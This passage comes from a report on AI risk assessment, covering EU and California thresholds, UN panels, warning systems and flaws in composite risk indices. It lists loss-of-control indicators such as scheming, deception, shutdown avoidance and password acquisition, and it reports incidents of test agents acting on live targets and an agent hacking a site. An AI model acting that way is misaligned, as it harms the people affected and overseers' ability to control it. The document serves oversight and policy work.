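The Microsoft trial shows how a count of measures can differ from their effect, and the same problem arises on a larger scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks. To find them, the team screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. It classified each mitigation by its aim, how it works, who should carry it out and the stage of an AI system's life at which it applies. The team used language models for much of the sorting, and people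 checked samples.

Someone responsible for fraud prevention could use the database to find measures they had overlooked. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the entries are proposals. The database doesn't cover which mitigations organisations use or how well they work, so the number proposed for a risk, whether three or 300, doesn't show how well that risk is controlled.

The same applies within one organisation. Suppose one bank has ten measures that each prevent 2% of the fraud that reaches them, and another has a single measure that prevents half. Counting measures on a checklist would give the first bank ten times the second's score, but the first bank's losses fall by only about 18% (1 − 0.98^10), compared with 50% at the second.

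To measure the effect, a bank could call back the customers behind a random half of its large transfers and compare how many frauds succeed in each half. If 300 succeed without the call and 150 with it, the call halves the success rate at that bank. The national effect could still be smaller if fraudsters move to other banks. Detecting this would require studying several banks at once.

Government bodies are better placed than any single bank to do such work. AISI has set up a societal resilience team with four priorities: fraud and crime, over-reliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence, and financial instability. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team intends to study which groups are vulnerable, track where people use AI, and stress-test possible mitigations to see which work. Mitigations are much easier to trial for fraud, which happens every day, than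 for a power grid failure.

### What experts expect mitigations to achieve

Assessors often have to rely on judgement for rare or future harms. Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel about a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. For each scenario, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

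The panel's members came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. Members rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. On average, they expected pragmatic mitigations to lower the severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The average probability of catastrophe fell considerably for several of the worst risks:

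| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. The five are the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and rising inequality and unemployment at 11%. The fall looks larger than the changes in the estimates because a risk that drops from 11% to 9% is no longer counted. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

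Business as usual includes everything that companies and governments already do to reduce risk, so the gap between the scenarios is an estimate of what further effort would achieve. By the experts' figures, more than half of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities would remain even with that effort.

Saeri and colleagues described the pragmatic mitigations scenario in a single sentence because a more specific version, such as a percentage of national income, might have anchored people on a number that meant little to them. But one expert may have imagined better testing by a few companies, while another imagined binding laws in every large country. In that case, the average of their answers combines judgments about different policies and doesn't describe any particular one.

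It is also unclear why the risks with the highest probabilities fell most. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or may have had existing work in mind. The larger falls could also simply reflect the higher starting points, since a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one at 10%. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost.

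Specialists may also overestimate how likely disasters are. Saeri and colleagues cite evidence that experts in a field often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. If the panel overestimated both scenarios by the same factor, the absolute numbers would be wrong but the relative reductions would be unaffected. The last column of the table is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than the two before it, though it still records opinions about an undefined package of measures.

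### Preparing without a forecast

Governments often have to decide before anyone can give a good estimate of probability. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 4 December 2026) presents a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide starts by distinguishing risk from uncertainty, in which nobody can reliably estimate how likely an event is, how severe it would be, or both.

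Many emerging AI risks are of this kind, because there is little historical evidence and models change quickly. Officials may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks their country will suffer. If they wait for conclusive data, it may arrive too late to prevent the harm. The guide therefore advises them to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep their ability to change course as they learn more.

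The fraud example shows why this advice is attractive. Suppose nobody knows whether better voice tools will cause losses of $10 million, $75 million or $400 million a year. If the banks' two defences work equally well at every scale, they leave 30% of the loss in each case. A call-back also stops a human impersonator as readily as a cloned voice, so it would be of some use even if the forecasts about AI were completely wrong.

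But the advice doesn't remove the need for estimates, because defences cost money. At $20 million a year, these two defences would cost more than the $7 million they would save from a $10 million loss, but far less than the $52.5 million they would save from a $75 million loss. They would break even at a gross loss of about $29 million ($20 million ÷ 70%). An official who can't forecast the loss may still be able to judge whether it is likely to exceed $29 million, which is much easier.

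A government with money for either medical stockpiles or stronger bank checks has to consider how likely each danger is, as well as how vulnerable the country is to it. When those likelihoods are uncertain, measures that help against several dangers are the safest choice. Hospitals can use backup generators after a cyberattack, a storm or an ordinary fault, so the case for buying them depends less on any one forecast.

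### Whether resilience excuses weak control at the source

Some critics distrust the whole emphasis on resilience because they think it can make the spread of a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to people downstream, who then have to adjust to choices that others made. Simons and colleagues set out this objection, although they favour building resilience themselves. They note that technology companies have used the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. In the Microsoft documents, they found that advice on recommended uses shifted responsibility for safe deployment towards customers.

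Acting early also has practical advantages. CETaS and CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers, ranks interventions by preference and favours those that act where a risk first arises. If a developer stops its voice model from imitating real people, it protects the customers of every bank. Otherwise, each bank must build its own defence, and customers of the slowest bank remain exposed.

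The experts in the Delphi study mostly agreed that users and the affected public have only minimal to moderate responsibility, because they have little power to reduce the risk. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms, which the expert called "the best point of intervention" even though individuals choose to share false stories. Saeri and colleagues describe the resulting incentives as a moral hazard, since a developer that spends more on safety bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

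Bernardi and colleagues would accept much of this. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models and access, and recommend that companies release powerful systems in stages so that everyone else has time to prepare. They reply to critics that control at the source isn't enough. A country that relied on model refusals would have no defence against criminals with a downloaded voice model.

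The right balance depends on the harm. Capable voice models are already available and banks can recover some stolen money, so much of the effort against fraud should go to late defences. Recovery from a biological attack is much harder, so the case for restricting dangerous capabilities and access to them is stronger. Stockpiles and disease surveillance are still worth having because restrictions may fail.

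The objection is most serious when one party does less because another has added a defence. Suppose the developer of a popular voice model drops its safeguards because banks now ring their customers back. The success rate without call-backs doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%, and the call-backs halve it to 0.3% again. With no other new defence, losses stay at $75 million, and the banks' spending only offsets the developer's decision. A report of residual risk alone would show no change. If the assessor also published the risk before call-backs, readers would see that it had doubled to $150 million and could ask the developer why.

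## How governments turn factors into thresholds, designations and warnings

An assessor who finds that a developer has dropped its safeguards can publish the finding, but usually only a government can make the developer restore them. Governments can act on such findings in several ways. They can set a threshold, a fixed value such as an amount of training compute, above which extra duties apply. They can designate a model by examining it and placing it in a legal category. They can also set up a warning system, in which analysts watch for agreed signs of danger and alert the people who should respond.

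### How the European Union designates a model

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Bengio and colleagues point out that the Act uses this term for large-scale harm, whereas their own report uses it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The changes postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change to the text and shows none to the criteria for systemic risk or the compute threshold.

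A model enters the systemic-risk category automatically if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

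The Commission can also designate a model that doesn't meet the condition but has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Either way, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

| Criterion | What it mainly indicates | Figure in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly | None |
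| Quality or size of the training data | Capability, indirectly | None |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Capability, indirectly | 10^25 operations |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Capability | None |
| Benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Capability and autonomy | None |
| Reach in the EU's internal market | Adoption | 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
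| Number of registered end users | Adoption | None |

A model that exceeds 10^25 operations is in the category unless its developer successfully argues for an exception. If a model has 10,000 business users, the law presumes only that its reach gives it a high impact on the market, which is one of seven considerations. A simple chatbot with 50,000 business customers would therefore stay outside the category unless the Commission designated it.

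Annex XIII has no weights or formula, so it works more like a dashboard than a composite index. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria". This lets officials give the most weight to whatever matters most in a particular case. The Commission explains in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

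A list without weights can also lead officials to count the same fact more than once. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the first three criteria largely overlap. If a developer triples a model's parameters and keeps the same data, training compute also triples, and an official might treat the two increases as separate reasons for concern even though both result from one decision.

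The user criteria don't count people who download an open-weight model, so a model that millions of people run could have few registered users. None of the seven criteria covers how the developer releases the model, how easily users can remove its safeguards, or how often it misbehaves. The list therefore works better for identifying powerful or popular models than for identifying a moderately capable model that is dangerous because anyone can modify it.

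Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and 300 businesses try it. Another company trains an efficient agent with 6 × 10^24 operations and sells it to 40,000 businesses, which let it make payments. Only the laboratory must notify the Commission, although a fault in the company's agent could do far more damage. To cover the agent, the Commission would have to notice, study and designate it, which takes staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

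The developer of a model that enters the category must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

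The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, and it will face pressure both to lower and to raise it. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering equally capable models. But as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed 10^25 operations, and raising the threshold would let a small staff concentrate on the most dangerous ones.

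### Why the Code of Practice has two lists

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks "including their sources", but it doesn't explain in detail how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other way. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. A developer that meets such a standard gains a legal presumption of compliance, which the Code can't provide.

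The Code contains both a list of factors and a list of harms. The factors, which it calls sources of systemic risk, include:

- capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- propensities, such as a tendency to deceive people;
- affordances, such as access to tools or critical infrastructure;
- the way the developer releases and distributes the model;
- the number of business users and end users;
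- the number, ability and motivation of the actors who might misuse the model.

This covers much more than Annex XIII, including propensities, release and actors. The harm list has only four specified risks, which every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The list of specified risks sets a minimum for what a developer must assess. With only a list of factors, a developer could measure its model's autonomy and number of users in great detail and never ask whether the model helps people make a biological weapon. Specifying risks also helps the developer decide what is acceptable, because it can judge a risk of cyberattacks but can't judge "tool use" without knowing what harm might follow.

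Signatories must also identify other systemic risks that their model could pose, because developers would have little reason to look beyond the four specified risks if those were the only ones they had to assess. The sources of risk help them do this. Threats to fundamental rights, for example, aren't one of the four, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) includes them among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. The sources also help developers analyse the specified risks. For example, an agent's ability to work for days without supervision and obtain passwords is relevant to both cyberattacks and loss of control, so one set of tests can inform both assessments.

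The final decision relies on fewer factors than the analysis does. For each risk, a signatory must define tiers of increasing danger in terms of capabilities. It may also include propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A developer could therefore record that its model is easy to modify and has many malicious users, and still use tiers that depend only on what the model can do. Such tiers are easier to test, but some of the listed factors may have no effect on whether the developer releases the model.

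### What a threshold should measure

California has approached the problem mainly through thresholds. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, and asked researchers to recommend a better approach. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared four kinds of property that a threshold can measure:

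| Property | Example | When it becomes known | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | At any time | Small companies can build influential and risky models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | It doesn't reflect how people distribute and use the model |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development | Experts may disagree about which tests to trust |
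| Impact | Number of commercial users | After deployment | Developers of open models may not know it |

Governments use all four in other industries. The United States exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from some workplace-injury record-keeping, which is comparable to a threshold based on the AI developer. American air-pollution rules depend partly on how many tons a factory emits. Laboratories test children's products for compliance with a limit of 100 parts per million of lead. The EU has stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

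Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start with the purpose of the rule. In a rule against voice fraud, a threshold based on the number of employees would probably exempt a start-up that sells excellent voice clones. A compute threshold would probably exempt it too, because models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. A test of how well the model imitates real people would measure the danger directly. A threshold based on the number of users would cover the start-up only after many people, perhaps including many fraudsters, had the product.

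The property most relevant to risk isn't always a practical basis for a threshold. A regulator can't require careful selection of training data if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule applies. Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a developer meets the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many concluded that it didn't. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, but to check training compute they may need access to the developer's computing records.

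Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't use compute alone, though it may be useful as a first filter that is easy to apply. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, five of which are dangerous. A compute filter selects 20 models for close testing, including four of the five dangerous ones. The regulator avoids 90% of the testing but misses one dangerous model, and testing the 20 more thoroughly won't find it. Regulators therefore also need a way to reach models below the threshold, such as the EU's power to designate them. The California report describes that power as an example of useful flexibility.

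### What California adopted

As signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information about it. The fullest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

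SB 53 therefore combines a cost threshold with a developer threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against relying on compute alone, and they considered general measures of company size undesirable because small companies such as DeepSeek can build important models. Still, the combination spares start-ups the most expensive paperwork, and both figures are fairly easy to establish from a company's own records.

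But a developer has the fullest duties only if it meets both tests, so those duties don't cover dangerous models that either test misses. If each test independently covered 80% of dangerous models, only 64% would come from developers with the fullest duties. Recent changes in training make the compute test less reliable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they may not count as frontier models in California. Anthropic would still have duties if any of its other models exceeded the threshold.

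California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but legislators would have to adopt them. The European Commission can amend its threshold more directly. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators need to be able to replace a measure as well as change its value. If compute stops predicting capability, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 may only postpone the problem.

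### Indicators and indications

Thresholds and designations apply to particular models or companies. Some dangers first appear as scattered incidents across many models, and a warning system suits these better. Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to detect threats such as a coming attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to situations where people can no longer stop an AI system, limit what it does or undo the results.

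In this method, an indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance would be a sign of danger, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. In the fraud case, an indicator might be "a cloned voice deceives a bank clerk in a live conversation". If a bank records such a call, the recording is an indication. Risk assessment usually uses "indicator" more broadly, for any measurement that stands for a factor.

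Choosing indicators beforehand makes it harder to dismiss inconvenient evidence. A company that has already agreed that secretly copying files would be a warning sign can't easily describe the first case as harmless. The Institute proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people who operate the system;
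- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as passwords or access to other computers;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend;
- gradual drift in a system's behaviour over time.

Indications then determine the warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
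| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is large |

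The Institute for Security and Technology finds that all seven indicators have appeared in both experiments and real deployments, which puts the world at Level 2 or higher. Yet in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Both assessments can be right, because the scale mostly measures how common the behaviours are. A weak chatbot that often lies to customers could produce a higher level than a very capable agent that has evaded its operators once, although the agent would be more concerning. The scale would be more useful alongside a measure of how much damage the systems could do.

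The levels also depend partly on the number of incidents, so a move from Level 2 to Level 3 might mean that agents have become harder to control, or only that ten times as many are in use.

Some incidents are hard to place on the scale. In AISI's July 2026 incident, agents in a research exercise acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. An analyst could classify this as Level 1 because the agents were in a test, or as Level 2 because the targets were real. Stan describes another incident that month, in which a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Analysts could also disagree about whether the two incidents form a "consistent pattern", so the level could depend on who sets it.

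### Who acts on a warning

A warning is useful only if someone responds. The Institute wants technical staff and executives to agree on responses before a danger becomes critical, but its levels don't assign a response to anyone. A regulator, a developer and a hospital that uses the developer's agent could all accept that the world has reached Level 3 while each waits for the others to act.

The EU and California both specify who sends a warning and who receives it, though neither guarantees that the recipient will act. In the EU, the scientific panel sends a qualified alert to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can respond by designating the model. In California, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority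 within 24 hours.

Responsibility inside a company can be just as unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, if monitoring staff found an agent collecting passwords, the risk owner could suspend it and assurance staff could check that it had stopped.

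A warning system with firm consequences will sometimes interrupt harmless activity. Suppose a Level 3 warning requires a developer to suspend an agent for a week, which costs $50 million but prevents $2 billion in damage if the danger is real. The rule is worthwhile on average if at least one warning in 40 is genuine (50 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5%). A one-year ban costing $2.6 billion wouldn't be worthwhile even if every warning were genuine. Responses at early levels should therefore be cheap and reversible, such as closer monitoring. A government that waited until Level 5, when corrections no longer work, would have few useful responses left.

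### Two international assessments

Most governments can't test the leading models themselves and rely partly on international assessments. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage them. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with two to four specific risks under each heading. For example, it classes labour-market disruption as a systemic risk and unreliable advice as a malfunction.

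Unlike the interim report of 2024, this edition has no separate section on cross-cutting risk factors. The chapter on risk management covers some of them, including the limits of safety tests and the pressure on developers to move quickly. It also has sections on open-weight models and societal resilience. This arrangement makes it easier to look up a particular danger but harder to see how one factor contributes to several dangers.

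Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the new one leaves these mainly to other assessments, particularly that of a new United Nations (UN) panel. The narrower scope allowed a more detailed analysis, but a reader comparing the two editions could mistake the change in scope for a change in the risks.

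The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) has eight cross-cutting findings, then more detailed findings in seven domains, such as the economy, security and human rights. It covers benefits as well as risks but excludes military AI, because the UN resolution that created the panel limited it to civilian matters.

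Most of the eight cross-cutting findings resemble risk factors. They include capabilities that advance faster than anyone can measure or govern them, development by a handful of companies, and the spread of agents. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had another 15%. The panel also reports that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Two other findings, on the erosion of shared reality and on human rights, are closer to harms. Like the Code of Practice, the panel's report contains both risk factors and harms, but it doesn't clearly separate them.

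The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also argues that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Its evidence is that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The argument is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the difference may come from whom the researchers studied.

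Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel's report gives governments a score or a threshold, or recommends particular policies. The two aren't fully independent, since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. When they agree, governments should give that agreement less weight than if two separate teams had reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

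The UN panel acknowledges that little is known about which policies work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some are assessed only by inputs, such as whether a company has a policy. A government could report progress on such measures every year while the harm it wanted to prevent grew.

### Four models for UN risk assessment

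To find out whether policies work, governments need to compare risk from one year to the next. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at United Nations University, makes this argument in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. She describes four models that international bodies already use for other dangers:

| Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Scope | Existing example |
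|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN | Global | IPCC reports on climate change |
| UN | UN | National | Classification of food insecurity |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | National and global | World Health Organization monitoring of epidemic risk |
| UN | National bodies | National and global | World Bank climate data portal |

Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to begin with a global assessment, the simplest place to start, and its preliminary report took that form. A global assessment can identify dangers that cross borders, but it can't show whether Kenya is better prepared than last year or whether a new law in Brazil has worked.

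When the UN assesses each country itself, it can use the same method everywhere. The food insecurity system also lets aid agencies intervene once a country passes Level 2 on a five-level scale, whereas the loss-of-control scale doesn't link its measurements to action. UN assessments would be expensive, since the UN would need data and staff for every country it assessed. Fournier-Tombs suggests that an existing observatory, such as the OECD's, could do this work for the panel.

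Governments could instead assess themselves and report to the UN. They know their own laws and institutions best, but some would send late or incomplete reports, and some might prefer not to report that their own policies had failed. Others might apply the method differently, and financial authorities had a similar problem when banks disagreed about what counted as third-party AI. Having each country analyse shared data for itself would cost less and allow for national differences, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a common view of global risk.

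Fournier-Tombs argues that countries with little AI adoption have little AI risk. This is reasonable for accidents but not for misuse, which can come from abroad. The UN panel considers poorer countries disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer resources to prevent harm and recover from it. A national assessment based mainly on adoption would rank some of these countries' risk as low even though they might need the most help.

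Countries also have to agree to cooperate. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, that 20 other countries have signed the proposal, and that the EU supports it. The United States opposes international regulation of AI. Since most of the largest AI computing clusters are in the United States, a monitoring body without American cooperation would depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

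Whichever model the UN chooses, it will sometimes have to change its measures. AI models now answer about 95% of questions correctly on one science benchmark in the panel's report, so it can show little further progress. But replacing a measure can create a false trend. Suppose the panel reports that 30% of firms used AI in 2027, then adopts a broader definition and reports 45% in 2028. If it also calculated the 2028 figure under the old definition and got 33%, readers would know that only three points of the 15-point rise came from wider use. Publishing both figures for one year would add little to the cost of the survey.

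## Why combined factors lose precision

Combining accurate survey answers introduces errors, so a government that asks the same questions every year can still publish a misleading risk figure. An average can hide that the least careful hospitals also use AI the most, and a rating of 4 out of 5 may depend on one person's judgement. Most of these errors have at least a partial remedy.

### The choice of average

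Suppose assessors score two AI ecosystems from 0 to 10 on three factors, where a higher score means more danger. Ecosystem A has very capable models and poor safeguards, but hardly anyone uses AI there. Ecosystem B scores in the middle on all three.

| Ecosystem | Capability | Weakness of safeguards | Adoption | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
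| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Ecosystem A is riskier by the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), but B is riskier by the geometric mean. Both calculations are correct. They differ because A's two nines outweigh its one in the arithmetic mean, while the low score has much more influence on the geometric mean.

The better rule for combining factors depends on the harm. Low adoption limits accidents but not fraud from abroad, so the geometric mean makes A look much safer from fraud than it is.

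INFORM, the index of humanitarian risk, uses both arithmetic and geometric means, at different levels. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, explain that before averaging indicators geometrically, its developers reverse the scores so that low numbers mean more risk, then reverse the result back. Low numbers pull a geometric mean down more than an arithmetic one, so this method emphasises the worst scores. Ecosystem A's scores would become 1, 1 and 9, with a geometric mean of 2.1, which converts back to 7.9. B would stay at 6. A's risk is 4.3, 6.3 or 7.9, depending on the rule.

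The obvious remedy is to calculate the index under several rules and publish any change in the ranking. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek did this for INFORM, which covers 191 countries with 74 indicators. They found its scores and risk categories robust to changes in the formulas, weights and treatment of missing data. An AI index would need its own test, because averaging rules give the most similar results when factors rise and fall together, and an AI ecosystem could easily be as lopsided as A.

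An average can also lose information about its components. The audit found that INFORM's two drought indicators, the probability of drought and its past impact, have a correlation of −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. An average of two unrelated measures may describe neither of them well. Several natural-hazard indicators were also only weakly related to the overall score, so a reader could miss a large change in one of them. Publishing the components beside the total lets readers see such changes.

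Missing data can have a similar effect. When a country has no figure for one indicator, INFORM averages the others, which is the same as assuming the missing score equals their average. Luxembourg lacked a figure for adult literacy, so the calculation in effect gave it the same literacy score as Malaysia, where 95% of adults can read. The error is small here, but it could be large for AI, because a country that publishes nothing about incidents may score well on everything it does publish.

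### Averages that hide overlap

Multiplying two accurate averages can give a wrong total, as it did for fraudsters who differed in both skill and number of calls. The same happens to national figures when two factors are worst in the same places. Imagine a country where all hospitals are the same size. Half of them let AI handle 80% of their cases, and five in every 1,000 of those cases end in harm. The other half let AI handle 20% of their cases, with one harm per 1,000. Average adoption is 50% and the average harm rate is 3 per 1,000, so multiplying the averages gives 1.5 harms per 1,000 cases. The true figure is higher:

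½ × (80% × 5) + ½ × (20% × 1) = 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1

The difference is the covariance, which measures how far two factors rise and fall together:

Average of (adoption × harm rate) = average adoption × average harm rate + covariance

In this country, the covariance is 0.6. If the safer hospitals were the heavy users instead, the covariance would be −0.6 and the true figure would be 0.9.

Such errors can also reverse a ranking. In a second country, every hospital uses AI for 60% of cases and has a harm rate of 3, so the true figure is 1.8. Multiplying averages gives 1.5 for the first country and 1.8 for the second, so the second looks worse even though its patients are safer.

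The US Department of Homeland Security assessed terrorism risk with methods that multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, object that the formula leaves out correlations between the three terms, which can reverse its rankings. In an earlier chapter, Cox (2009) also warned that risks estimated this way are hard to total across several targets because they don't add up properly.

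The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favorable to the idea, calling threat, vulnerability and consequences a suitable way to break risk into parts. This is compatible with the objection, because the parts can help an analyst decide what to ask even when the analyst doesn't know enough about how the answers are related to multiply them. Brown and Cox's small invented examples prove that a reversal can happen but don't show how often it does.

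An assessor can avoid the error by multiplying the factors within each hospital before averaging the results. This requires adoption and harm data from the same hospitals, but many countries would have to take the two figures from separate surveys. Without matched data, the assessor could publish a range. If half the hospitals have high adoption and half have a high harm rate, but nobody knows whether they are the same hospitals, the true figure lies between 0.9 and 2.1.

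Even data on individual hospitals can hide departments where risk factors overlap. An emergency ward may use AI more than the rest of the hospital and have less time to check it. Collecting more detailed data takes more work, so an assessor can reasonably stop dividing the data once doing so would no longer affect the decision.

### Correlations and changes of direction

Choosing indicators because they correlated with past harm adds another risk, since some will correlate by chance if researchers test enough of them. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared 57 measures of countries' epidemic readiness with deaths in the pandemic. At the usual 5% standard of significance, about three of 57 irrelevant measures would appear to matter. The study therefore used a much stricter standard of 0.09%. Of the 50 most detailed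 measures, 30 passed the usual test in the expected direction, and 18 passed the strict one.

On one of the measures that failed the strict test, an indicator concerning outside evaluations of health and veterinary systems, countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.17). The result may be chance, or countries with weak systems may have had more reason to invite evaluators, so it doesn't show that evaluations cause deaths. An AI index built from correlations could wrongly score safety audits as harmful if companies tend to commission them after something has gone wrong.

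To guard against this, an assessor should be able to explain how each factor causes harm and should look for evidence of what happens when the factor changes. If hospitals introduce an AI tool in different months, for example, researchers can check whether harm rises at each hospital soon after its own start date. That pattern would be better evidence that the tool causes harm than a simple comparison between hospitals with and without it.

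A causal factor can also raise one harm while lowering another. Openness, for example, may increase biological attacks and reduce cyberattacks. Suppose releasing a model's weights prevents $40 million a year in cyber losses but adds $35 million in expected biological losses. A study of total losses would find a net reduction of only $5 million, and an assessor might drop openness from the index as unimportant. Counting openness as a risk would also be wrong, because every hospital that used an open model to find flaws in its software would make its country look more dangerous.

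Assessors can handle openness by scoring it separately for each harm. Adoption is harder to score because it can raise or lower the risk of even a single harm. For example, more use of AI may reduce fraud at a bank where analysts check the AI's proposed rules for blocking payments, but fraudsters may learn to manipulate the system if nobody checks the rules. Since the effect of adoption depends on oversight, an index would need to score the combination instead of adding separate points for adoption and poor oversight.

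### Scores that depend on judgement

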